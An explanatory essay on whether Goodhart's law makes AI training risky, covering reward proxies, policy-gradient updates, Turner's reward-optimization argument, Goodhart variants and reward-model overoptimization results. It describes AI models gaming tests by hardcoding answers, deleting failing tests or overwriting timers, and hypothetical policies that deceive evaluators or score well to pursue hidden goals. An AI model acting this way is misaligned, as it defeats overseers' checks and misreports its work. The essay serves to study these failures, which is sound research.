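# Does Goodhart's law make AI training risky if no system ever maximizes the proxy?

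## What is a proxy in AI training, and what would it mean for a policy to maximize it?

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People in AI safety use it to argue that training can be risky. Developers cannot write down everything they want from an AI system (the true objective), so they train the system on something they can measure instead (a proxy). The argument is that if training optimizes the proxy hard enough, the system will score well but behave badly. Critics answer that this argument depends on the system seeking the highest possible score, and that training does not produce such systems. If the critics are right, the question is whether training on a proxy is still risky.

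Suppose a company wants a model to write working software. Nobody can check every program by hand, so the company attaches automatic tests to a large set of programming tasks and rewards programs that pass. One task asks for a function that takes a date in any common format and returns the day of the week, and the tests try five dates. A function that handles dates properly will pass, but so will one that recognizes only those five dates and returns the expected answers, even though it is useless for any other date. If the finished model often writes the useless kind, it may be choosing whatever it expects to score best. Or training may have made a habit more common because it happened to score well, without the model aiming at the score at all.

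### How the reward enters training

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to each whole program it could write. This makes the model a policy, which is a rule that gives every possible output a probability in every situation. The reward is a number that the training process assigns to an output.

In the coding example, the tests supply that number. Most chatbot requests have no test to run, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF begins with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score the features that people prefer. The policy then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts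 the policy. Lambert treats the reward as a proxy because even a very well trained reward model is at best correlated with how useful the chatbot turns out to be. For code and mathematics, a checking function can replace the reward model, and Lambert notes that the learning algorithms stay the same. A test suite is more exact than a reward model, but it is still a proxy, since the tests in the coding example check only five dates and the code has to work for all of them.

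The algorithms in question are mostly policy-gradient methods. Lambert reduces them to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, s is the prompt, a is the output, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that output. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the output more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the output was. The update makes the output more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

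Suppose the policy writes four programs for the date task. One handles dates properly and passes. Another has the five answers typed in and also passes. The other two crash, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Using raw rewards makes the updates noisy, so most methods first subtract a baseline, often the average reward of the other samples. For each passing program, the other three average 1/3, so its multiplier is +2/3. For each crashing program, the other three average 2/3, so its multiplier is −2/3. For each program, the training code computes the direction that would make its tokens more likely, multiplies that direction by the program's multiplier, and adds the result to the parameters. In this simple version, every token in a program gets the same multiplier, including variable names and comments.

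The honest program and the fake one both got +2/3. The formula could not distinguish them, because Ψ is the only information about quality that enters the update. Code outside the network computed the number after the programs were finished and used it to scale a change in the weights, so the number never passed through the policy. The procedure does not require the network to represent tests, graders or rewards.

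Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, makes this point by comparing training to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, whereas people tend to imagine a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. The breeding eventually produces a dog that sits on command, without any dog ever getting a biscuit. The comparison accurately shows what the algorithm needs, but neither it nor the equation settles what a particular model has learned. A developer can put the score into the model's input, and a model that has read about reinforcement learning on the internet, or that can open the test file, may form quite a detailed picture of its grader.

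How much training strengthens a habit depends on how often the policy already shows it. In the simplest case, where each way of answering has its own adjustable parameter, the average push on that parameter equals the current probability of answering that way times the margin by which its reward beats the policy's average. Suppose the policy writes a proper date function 30% of the time, a hardcoded one 2% of the time, and a failing one otherwise. If the first two earn a reward of 1 and failures earn 0, the average reward is 0.32. The proper function then gets a push of 0.30 × 0.68, or about 0.20, while the hardcoded one gets about 0.014. On a harder task, where a proper solution turns up once in a thousand attempts and a hardcoded one still turns up 2% of the time, the hardcoded answer gets twenty times the push of the proper one. Because this calculation doesn't include the model's aims,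 it makes sense to treat training pressure as separate from them.

Researchers track how far training has moved a policy with the KL divergence, a comparison between the new policy's probabilities and those of a frozen copy from before training:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{init}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{init}(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If training raises the share of proper date functions from 30% to 60% and of hardcoded ones from 2% to 4%, the divergence is about 0.21 nats, counting only the three kinds of outcome. This number doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. RLHF usually penalizes the policy in proportion to the divergence, to prevent excessive drift. Lambert observes that many training runs on checkable tasks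 now omit the penalty.

### Three processes that go by the name of optimization

Training searches among possible parameter settings for ones that score better. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the learning algorithm the "base optimizer" and the criterion it selects for the "base objective". Textbooks that define reinforcement learning as the maximization of reward correctly describe what this algorithm is designed to do, but "maximize" overstates what it does. A policy-gradient update makes incremental improvements to the current policy, and it can directly reinforce only outputs that the policy already sometimes produces.

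A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and choose among its outputs. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With the date task at its starting point (30% proper, 2% hardcoded), best-of-four returns a passing program about 79% of the time. Hardcoded programs make up 2% of what the policy writes but about 5% of what the user receives, so picking by score amplifies the fake answers too, even though the policy was never trained on this reward. The system as a whole, policy plus selection step, chooses the highest-scoring of the n answers, but the policy alone does not maximize the score.

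Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning to optimize against the same kind of reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. Choosing from 1,000 samples gives about 6 nats, and choosing from 60,000 gives only about 10. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, building on the previous one, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The paper concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across the two methods.

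The policy itself may also search when it faces a task. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition depends on the system's internal algorithm. Their example of something that doesn't qualify is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but does no searching, since its designer did that. A trained network may be like the bottle cap, or it may have come to run its own search, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer.

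A policy that searches may be searching for something other than reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, an agent that looks for red things would navigate competently to the wrong place.

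Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, makes a similar distinction between existing methods. A direct optimizer works out each answer as it is needed, as a chess program does when it explores the tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer applies a mapping it has already learned from situations to responses. Policy-gradient training produces amortized optimizers and uses reward only to update them. Many systems combine the two approaches, such as AlphaGo, which played Go by using learned guesses to guide an explicit tree search. Millidge also allows that search could arise inside a network, or across successive steps of text that the network writes and then reads back, though the architecture common in 2022 seemed to make powerful internal search difficult.

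Coding agents now carry out a search that we can watch. They write a draft, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The search has a target, but the loop looks much the same whether that target is a working function, passing tests, or the score that a trainer will record.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers only systems that compare candidates, which excludes control processes such as thermostats. A controller can steer toward an outcome without containing an explicit score, and an observer may have to infer what that outcome is. A policy might push steadily toward high scores in the same way, and an inspector looking for an internal search would miss it.

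### What Turner means by a reward optimizer

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the best-known statement of the critics' side, defines a reward optimizer by its behavior. Such an agent gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner's example is receiving the reward of eating pizza without eating any. The coding model would face this kind of choice if it could either leave the date function broken while the log records a pass, or repair the function while a faulty grading server records a zero. A reward optimizer would choose the recorded pass, and would keep doing so in similar choices. Ordinary training offers few such choices, because the model usually gets the reward when it does the task and not otherwise.

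Turner says that an agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward or searching for it. This is nearly the reverse of Hubinger and colleagues' approach, and the two approaches can classify the same system in opposite ways. Turner would count a policy as a reward optimizer if it had many habits that each happen to favor the recorded pass, while Hubinger and colleagues would not consider it an optimizer at all. They would, however, count the agent that plans its way to red objects as an optimizer, although it is not a reward optimizer under Turner's definition.

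The most alarming form of the Goodhart argument requires a proxy maximizer, which is a policy that chooses its actions because it expects them to raise the proxy as far as possible. This definition concerns the policy's reasons, and choices of the kind Turner describes are only evidence of those reasons. Reward-seeking is a weaker notion that comes in degrees. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as representing one's grader and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can meet this definition whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It can also be somewhat reward-seeking while being far from willing to give up everything else for the score.

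In his essay, Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily, though he expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward. He also argues that a reward function's actual effect is to reshape the network, strengthening some ways of responding and weakening others, so that it works more like a schedule of reinforcement than a set of preferences. Many practitioners instead read it as a statement of how good each outcome is. The arithmetic of the update supports Turner's second claim fairly directly. His prediction needs further argument, and it could be false even if the second claim is true, since a process that reshapes a network might well shape it into something that pursues reward.

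The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE and PPO, two of the algorithms used in RLHF. "Model-free" means that the agent does not plan with a model of how its environment will respond. The claim does not cover a planner that ranks its possible actions by predicted reward, and Millidge says that reward is the target for such direct optimizers. The coding model in the running example, like every current chatbot, starts from a pretrained language model. Turner wrote in the original essay that this changes the situation in ways he had not yet tried to analyze.

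### Optimizing the signal and gaming the specification

Since then, language models have exploited their tests often enough that people began asking Turner whether reward was the target after all. He replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that the question conflates two behaviors. Reward optimization is trying to raise the numerical signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number, or by searching for the input that a particular reward model scores highest. Specification gaming is finding an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hardcoding the answers to the tests. The phrase "reward hacking" has covered both at least since Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016, and Turner blames the phrase for much of the confusion. He wrote that the behavior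 people had observed in deployed models was basically pure specification gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about.

In the date task, a model that types in five answers has gamed the specification, whether it did so out of habit or because it reasoned about its grade. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" and does it every time, without reasoning about reward. Exploits like these are therefore weak evidence that a policy aims at its reward.

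They are also weak evidence against it. Turner concedes in the same essay that nobody knows how to test reliably why a model took an action, since different motives can produce identical behavior. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might, he says, be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well. His verdict of "pure" specification gaming fits the kind of action people saw, but it cannot rest on knowledge of the motives behind it.

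The boundary between gaming the specification and attacking the reward is also unclear in some cases. One reader of Turner's later essay brought up a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. Another reader suggested classifying such cases by where in the causal chain the interference occurs, and counted the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera pointed at the scene, but granted that edge cases exist. Edge cases arise easily with coding models, because the tests are the grader. An agent that deletes a failing test has changed part of the mechanism that computes its reward, which is reward tampering by the usual definition, even though it may only have been trying to get the task marked as finished.

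Some readers doubted that the distinction matters much. One argued that a model set on doing whatever an untampered reward function would score highly is practically equivalent to a true reward optimizer, except in the rare case where it can write to the memory that holds the score. The reply was that developers confident of having a true reward optimizer would know what it was after, and should put most of their effort into protecting the reward from interference. If they had something looser, they would still need to find out what it had learned. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep the terms separate even where today's behavior looks the same under both.

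### Two readings of the argument

In a common story about RLHF, people can be fooled into approving bad answers, the model wants approval, and so the model learns to deceive. Ringer's essay splits this story into two. In one, people approve of behavior they would have rejected had they known more, and training makes it more likely, without anyone intending to deceive. In the other, training produces a policy with its own goal that correlates with human approval, and the policy deceives people to reach that goal.

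The Goodhart argument divides in much the same way, except that its stronger version specifies that the goal is the proxy itself. In that version, the danger comes from a proxy maximizer, a policy that would look for the highest score obtainable, including by methods that its designers never thought of and that never came up in training. It would have a reason to interfere with the grader whenever that would score higher than doing the task. If training does not produce such policies, the main premise of this version is false.

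The other reading requires only training pressure. If some of the policy's existing behavior scores well on the proxy without serving the true objective, training strengthens that behavior too. On this reading, showing that the policy has no interest in its reward would not show that training is safe. How much harm follows depends on how often undeserved scores occur, how strongly training amplifies the behavior that earns them, and how far the resulting habits carry over to new situations.

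The two readings call for different tests. Someone worried about a proxy maximizer would give the coding model a new way to raise its score, one that no training episode had ever reinforced, and see whether the model uses it even if that means doing the task worse. Someone worried about training pressure would first check how many of the programs that passed during training worked.

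## Does Goodhart's law need someone who aims at the measure?

If a measure fails only when somebody tries to raise it, Goodhart's law poses little danger when a policy doesn't aim at its reward. The training-pressure reading therefore requires that measures can also fail when nobody is trying to raise them. Goodhart's original remark doesn't show whether they can, because it came from an episode in which several parties had reasons to move the measure.

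### Whose target?

In the early 1970s, central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy. They wanted low inflation but could not set it directly, so each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had most steadily tracked national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central banking blog, apparently by the economist Charles Goodhart, he recalls commenting at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

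The more familiar version, about a measure that "becomes a target", came later. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, credits this wording to Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

Neither version specifies whose target the measure has become. Goodhart's wording mentions a purpose, but it is the controller's purpose, and in his case the controller was the central bank. Parker and colleagues define the law as the observation that measuring something changes how people behave, which adds a second party who responds. The account in *Goodhart's law* includes both parties. People under a new policy gain an incentive to adjust their behavior to meet the target. The authorities also want to report success, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

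It is still unclear whether a proxy in AI training becomes unreliable just because the developer uses it, or only if the policy also aims at it.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who wants states of the world that score high on a goal but can observe only a proxy, so the regulator permits only states whose proxy score passes a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimization causes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. They acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

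The regressional variant comes from noise. When a proxy equals the goal plus random error, picking a high score means picking partly for merit and partly for lucky error, even if the candidates are completely inert.

The extremal variant does not need anybody to game the measure either. It comes from moving outside the range where people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The proxy may rest on a simplification that was roughly right for ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can handle, so a rule connecting measured wind to storm damage stops working there.

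The causal variant does require someone to act, namely the regulator. Suppose the developers of the coding model notice that good programs tend to have plenty of comments, so they instruct the model to write more comments. The comment count goes up without anyone cheating, but the programs are no better, because the comments were never what made them good. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who places windmills according to measured wind speeds, after which the windmills slow the wind. They point out that this can happen even to a regulator who understands the relationships correctly.

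Only the adversarial variant needs another party with purposes of its own. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras for the payment, which raised the proxy, the number of dead cobras handed in.

In another form, the other party has no interest in the proxy as such. It knows how the regulator will select, and arranges for that selection to serve a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

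$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

where the regulator selects on the proxy M_R, which is the regulator's goal G_R plus an error X. The other party moves first and selects for a high product of its own goal G_A and that same error. If the error averages zero, a high product comes about either when both factors are large and positive or when both are large and negative. The regulator then keeps cases with a high M_R, which tend to have a positive error, so the ones that survive also tend to serve the other party's goal. A company that supplies training data could do something similar if it wanted its product recommended. It would make sure that the answers recommending the product were also ones that the grader tends to overrate.

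The strategist in the adversarial variant doesn't have to maximize the proxy, and it doesn't have to be the policy. The variant would also include a policy that scored well in training so that it could pursue an unrelated goal later, and Ringer's policy that deceives people to reach a goal correlated with their approval. Evidence that models don't care about reward would not rule these cases out.

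### How much of a winning score is luck?

The effect of the regressional variant is simple to calculate. Let X be the true value of a program, Z the error in its score, and M = X + Z the proxy. Suppose X and Z are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer scores 100 programs and keeps the one with the highest M.

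For normal variables, the expected true value rises in a straight line with the proxy score, and the slope of the line is the covariance of X and M divided by the variance of M. Because the error is independent of the true value, the covariance is just Var(X). The variance of M is the sum of the two variances. This gives

$$E[X \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; m$$

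Both variances are 1, so the ratio is one half. On average, half of any score is merit and half is luck.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The proxy has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41 and the top proxy score averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. The winning program's expected true value is half of that, or about 1.77. A program picked at random would average 0, and a judge who could see true value directly would pick one averaging 2.51. Selecting by the proxy is therefore better than picking at random, but the winner's proxy score is on average twice its true value.

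Choosing from 10,000 programs instead of 100 raises the expected proxy score to about 5.45 and the expected true value to about 2.72. The proxy overstates the true value by more than before (2.72 instead of 1.77), but the developer still ends up with a better program. As long as the errors are normal, more selection always helps in this model, though the true value rises by less than the score. Some of the theorems on unbounded loss concern errors that are extreme more often. A worse proxy, with an error variance of 3 instead of 1, raises the expected score of the best of 100 programs to about 5.02 but lowers its expected true value to about 1.25.

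Choosing programs by their proxy score leaves a group of candidates that the proxy is worse at telling apart. Its correlation with true value is about 0.71 across all programs, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy score. In that sense, selection alone is enough to stop the proxy from being a good measure. That is a reason to call this Goodhart's law, even though the true value follows the same straight line at every score and nothing seems to collapse.

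Regression to the mean may explain part of the breakdown Goodhart described in 1975. The central banks picked measures of money with unusually steady records, which were probably partly luck. The measures were therefore likely to become somewhat less steady even if no bank, trader or borrower had changed anything. Goodhart didn't say how much of the breakdown came from this and how much from people responding.

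### One bad fruit in ten thousand

In the normal model, selection never made the outcome worse, but it can when a few candidates score extremely well and are worthless. Garrabrant uses fruit as an example. Sweet fruit is usually nutritious, so sugar is a reasonable proxy for nutrients. But suppose one fruit in 10,000 is pure sugar, with the highest sugar score and no nutrients.

If one in 10,000 fruits is pure sugar, someone who samples 10 fruits and eats the sweetest has about a 0.1% chance of eating pure sugar (1 − 0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). With a sample of 100,000, that chance is above 99.99%.

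To see what happens in between, suppose that ordinary fruits average 5 units of nutrients with a standard deviation of 1, and that their sugar scores equal their nutrients plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. This is the previous model with a different average and the rare bad fruit added.

| Fruits sampled | Chance that the sample includes a pure-sugar fruit | Average nutrients in the sweetest fruit |
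|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0 |

Choosing fruit by sugar improves the diet at first, but the improvement levels off somewhere between 100 and 1,000 fruits. The diet then collapses while the sugar score keeps rising. Selection alone causes this harm, since the fruit has no goals and the person choosing only wants to eat well.

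Ordinary checks on the proxy would probably miss the problem. A survey of 1,000 random fruits has a 90% chance of containing no pure-sugar fruit. Even a complete survey would barely reveal the problem. If pure-sugar fruit has a sugar score 8 units above average, for example, including it lowers the overall correlation between sugar and nutrients only from about 0.71 to 0.70.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, an essay on these variants, is more optimistic and treats both regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid. In the fruit example, that would mean stopping at a sample of a few hundred. But the right place to stop depends on how common the bad fruit is, which someone who has only seen ordinary fruit doesn't know. They would have to keep checking nutrients separately as the selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues did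 much the same for reward models, and used the four variants to interpret their results.

The example so far involves a single choice from a fixed supply. Manheim and Garrabrant mention another case, evolutionary selection, where the survivors of one round supply the candidates for the next. This is closer to how training works. Suppose the owner of a very large orchard replants each year from only the sweetest tenth of the fruit, and every fruit breeds true. Pure-sugar fruit is always selected, so its share grows tenfold a year, from 0.01% to 0.1%, then 1%, then 10%. After the fourth replanting, nothing else is left. No single step was extreme, because the owner only ever kept the sweetest tenth.

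### Selection in animals and laboratories

Researchers outside AI have described the same process in systems where nobody seems to be trying to beat the measure. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call it "proxy failure" when a proxy diverges, partly or completely, from the goal it stands for. Their first example is deliberate gaming. In 1902, officials in Hanoi paid a bounty on rat tails, and soon rats without tails were running around the city while some residents bred rats for the money. But their definition of an "agent" covers anything that a proxy rewards or selects, even if it isn't conscious or active.

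One of their examples is the young of some marsupials. The mother bears more young than she has teats, and the newborns have to crawl to the pouch and attach themselves. In one observation of Virginia opossums, 18 newborns reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. Speed serves as a proxy for health, and the newborns have exceptionally strong forearms. A weak newborn whose growth went mostly into its forearms can beat a healthier, evenly developed one to a teat. No newborn planned this; those with strong forearms survived more often and passed the trait on.

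John and colleagues argue that pressure toward proxy failure arises under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, through reward or selection, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. The date task meets both, since the tests determine the reward and a program can pass them without handling dates properly. Neither condition requires agents to intend to raise the proxy. Even when agents are passive, random variation will eventually produce whatever raises the proxy most efficiently.

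The paper notes that pressure on a proxy does not guarantee failure. A proxy may have such a direct causal link to the goal that nothing can raise one without the other. It may inflate and still be informative, as when everyone's scores rise but the order stays roughly the same. Whoever relies on the proxy may also face selection. A firm that rewards its sales staff for useless phone calls loses money, and has to change the measure or go out of business. How often proxies fail in nature is also disputed, since many biologists expect natural selection to remove signals that mislead the animals relying on them. The paper acknowledges that its claim that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure is a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing, and it has no formal model of the general mechanism.

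In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) formally modeled one particular case. They simulated 100 laboratories whose success depended on publishing. They assumed that every laboratory was honest and that none adjusted its methods to get ahead.

Each laboratory had a level of effort, meaning the care it took to avoid false positives. More effort made results more reliable but slowed the work. One new hypothesis in ten was true, and journals accepted every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round of research, the simulation drew ten laboratories at random and removed the oldest. It then drew another ten, and the one with the most accumulated credit founded a new laboratory, which inherited its methods with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million rounds and averaged the results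 of 50 runs for each setting.

They first held effort fixed and let the laboratories' power, their chance of detecting a true effect, vary. In this model, higher power also brings more false positives unless effort rises too. Power rose until every test came out positive, whether or not the hypothesis was true. They considered this case unrealistic, so they next held power at 80% and let effort vary. Effort fell, and the share of published findings that were false rose.

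Under the model's formulas, a laboratory at the starting level of effort has a false-positive rate of 5% and publishes about 5 true and 3 false findings per 100 rounds. At the lowest effort the model allows, its false-positive rate would be 67%, and it would publish about 8 true and 60 false findings. It would publish nearly nine times as many papers, and the false share would rise from 36% to 88%. The number of true findings also rises because careless work is faster, but the literature becomes less reliable because readers cannot tell which 8 of the 68 findings are true.

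Replication did not stop effort from falling. Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories repeat published work, made every replication publishable, and set the penalty for a finding that failed to replicate at 100 times the credit for publishing it. When they forced half of all studies to be replications, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

A simpler version of the model, without evolution, helped to explain why. With enough replication, careful laboratories could earn more on average than careless ones. But some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and these had the highest totals. The simulation let the top scorer in each sample reproduce, so selection depended on the highest total rather than the average. Best-of-n sampling also selects the top scorer, so it can favor a type of answer that is usually worse if its occasional successes score highest.

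The simulation shows that selection is enough to degrade research methods. It is less certain that this happened in real science. As evidence that it did, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite five decades of complaints about low power. Power would also have stayed flat if scientists had deliberately run low-effort studies to advance their careers, and Smaldino and McElreath think the truth is probably a mixture of selection and deliberate choice. They did not run a full sensitivity analysis of the simulation, although they tried to choose settings unfavorable to their argument. They expect the result to hold if negative findings are harder to publish or if lower effort increases output.

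### What a strategist changes

A measure can therefore fail without anyone aiming at it, but we can infer little from this about how bad the failure will be. The same proxy can help or harm depending on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which people care equally about happiness and beauty, have limited resources, and can measure only happiness. Maximizing happiness alone drives beauty to zero and leaves a total value of about 4.25. For people who began with 3 units of each, this is a loss from 6. For people who began with 2 of each, it is a small gain from 4, because beauty cannot fall below zero. In the examples of the opossums' forearms, the false findings and the pure-sugar fruit, the harm also depends on details of each case, and none of them gives a figure that would apply to an AI system.

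They also don't show that a strategist would make no difference. John and colleagues consider the causal and adversarial variants functionally equivalent because they differ only in the mechanism that raises the proxy. The outcomes may look alike, but the mechanism affects how much selection is needed to produce them. A shopper who picks the sweetest of ten fruits will almost never get pure sugar if it turns up once in 10,000. If a confectioner learns that shoppers choose by sweetness and puts candy on every stall, the same shopper will take the candy nearly every time. Blind selection can find the exploit only after it turns up by chance, whereas the confectioner could work it out from the rule and produce it at once. A policy that reasoned about its grader in order to beat it would be like the confectioner, and modest optimization would then offer much less protection.

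## What happens to true quality as training pushes on a learned reward?

The fruit and simulated laboratory examples show that selection alone can ruin a proxy, but their numbers were invented. Measuring the effect in a language model requires scoring many thousands of answers by both the proxy and the true objective, and human judgments are too expensive for that. So in 2022, Gao and colleagues used a second reward model in place of human judges.

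### A gold model in place of people

Their "gold" model, whose score they treated as the true objective, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Most of the experiments optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. These models are much smaller than today's, but researchers still copy the design.

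Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score kept rising under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, while the gold score rose, leveled off and then fell.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge, but the tornado's gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, it scored a pothole highest, and the gold score was 0.55. The gold score rises and then falls cleanly only in averages over many questions.

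The riddle also shows a weakness in the design, since the gold model preferred the pothole to the sponge and most people would not. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold labels. Real RLHF also has a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Two curves and their peaks

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and found a simple formula for each method:

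$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy. The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α controls how fast quality improves at first, and β controls how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The bracket in the formula equals β there, so the height is β·exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

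For best-of-n, 1,000 samples give a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, so d is 2.43. The table uses made-up coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show what the formula implies.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

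With these coefficients, ten samples give most of the available improvement. True quality declines slowly after the peak because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. A developer who went from 148 samples to 1,000 would hardly notice the loss, and the proxy score would be higher than ever.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the formula for reinforcement learning by trying several and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. That formula cannot be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. Both formulas imply that quality eventually falls without limit, but this extrapolates far beyond any experiment.

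A better proxy delays the damage. As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly and the gold score peaked higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not change the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, so the penalty acted much like early stopping, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings.

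*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a similar effect of proxy size in much larger reward models, comparing models of 7 to 72 billion parameters under one training recipe. The policy trained on the smallest reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), training on a proxy sometimes raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. A policy learns quickly when the reward gives its outputs widely different scores, and an inaccurate reward model may do this better than an accurate one. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the proxy and sometimes fell.

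### Falling quality with an unchanged policy

The best-of-n results are the most direct evidence on whether the policy has to aim at the proxy for true quality to fall. Best-of-n does not change the policy, so any aims it had were the same at every n and cannot explain why quality first rose with n and then fell. The proxy's errors and a larger pool of answers are enough to explain both the rise and the fall.

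Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the policy could in principle have learned to pursue the score. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to include adversarial Goodhart, in which someone works against the measure. They thought their models were too weak for it, but did not test this.

Comparing the two methods at equal proxy scores gives better evidence than comparing them at equal KL divergence. The curves then look similar. Reinforcement learning starts with a somewhat larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it reaches a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. If the trained policy had learned to exploit the proxy's errors, we would expect it to have clearly lower gold scores than best-of-n, which only selects among samples, at the same proxy score, and it did not.

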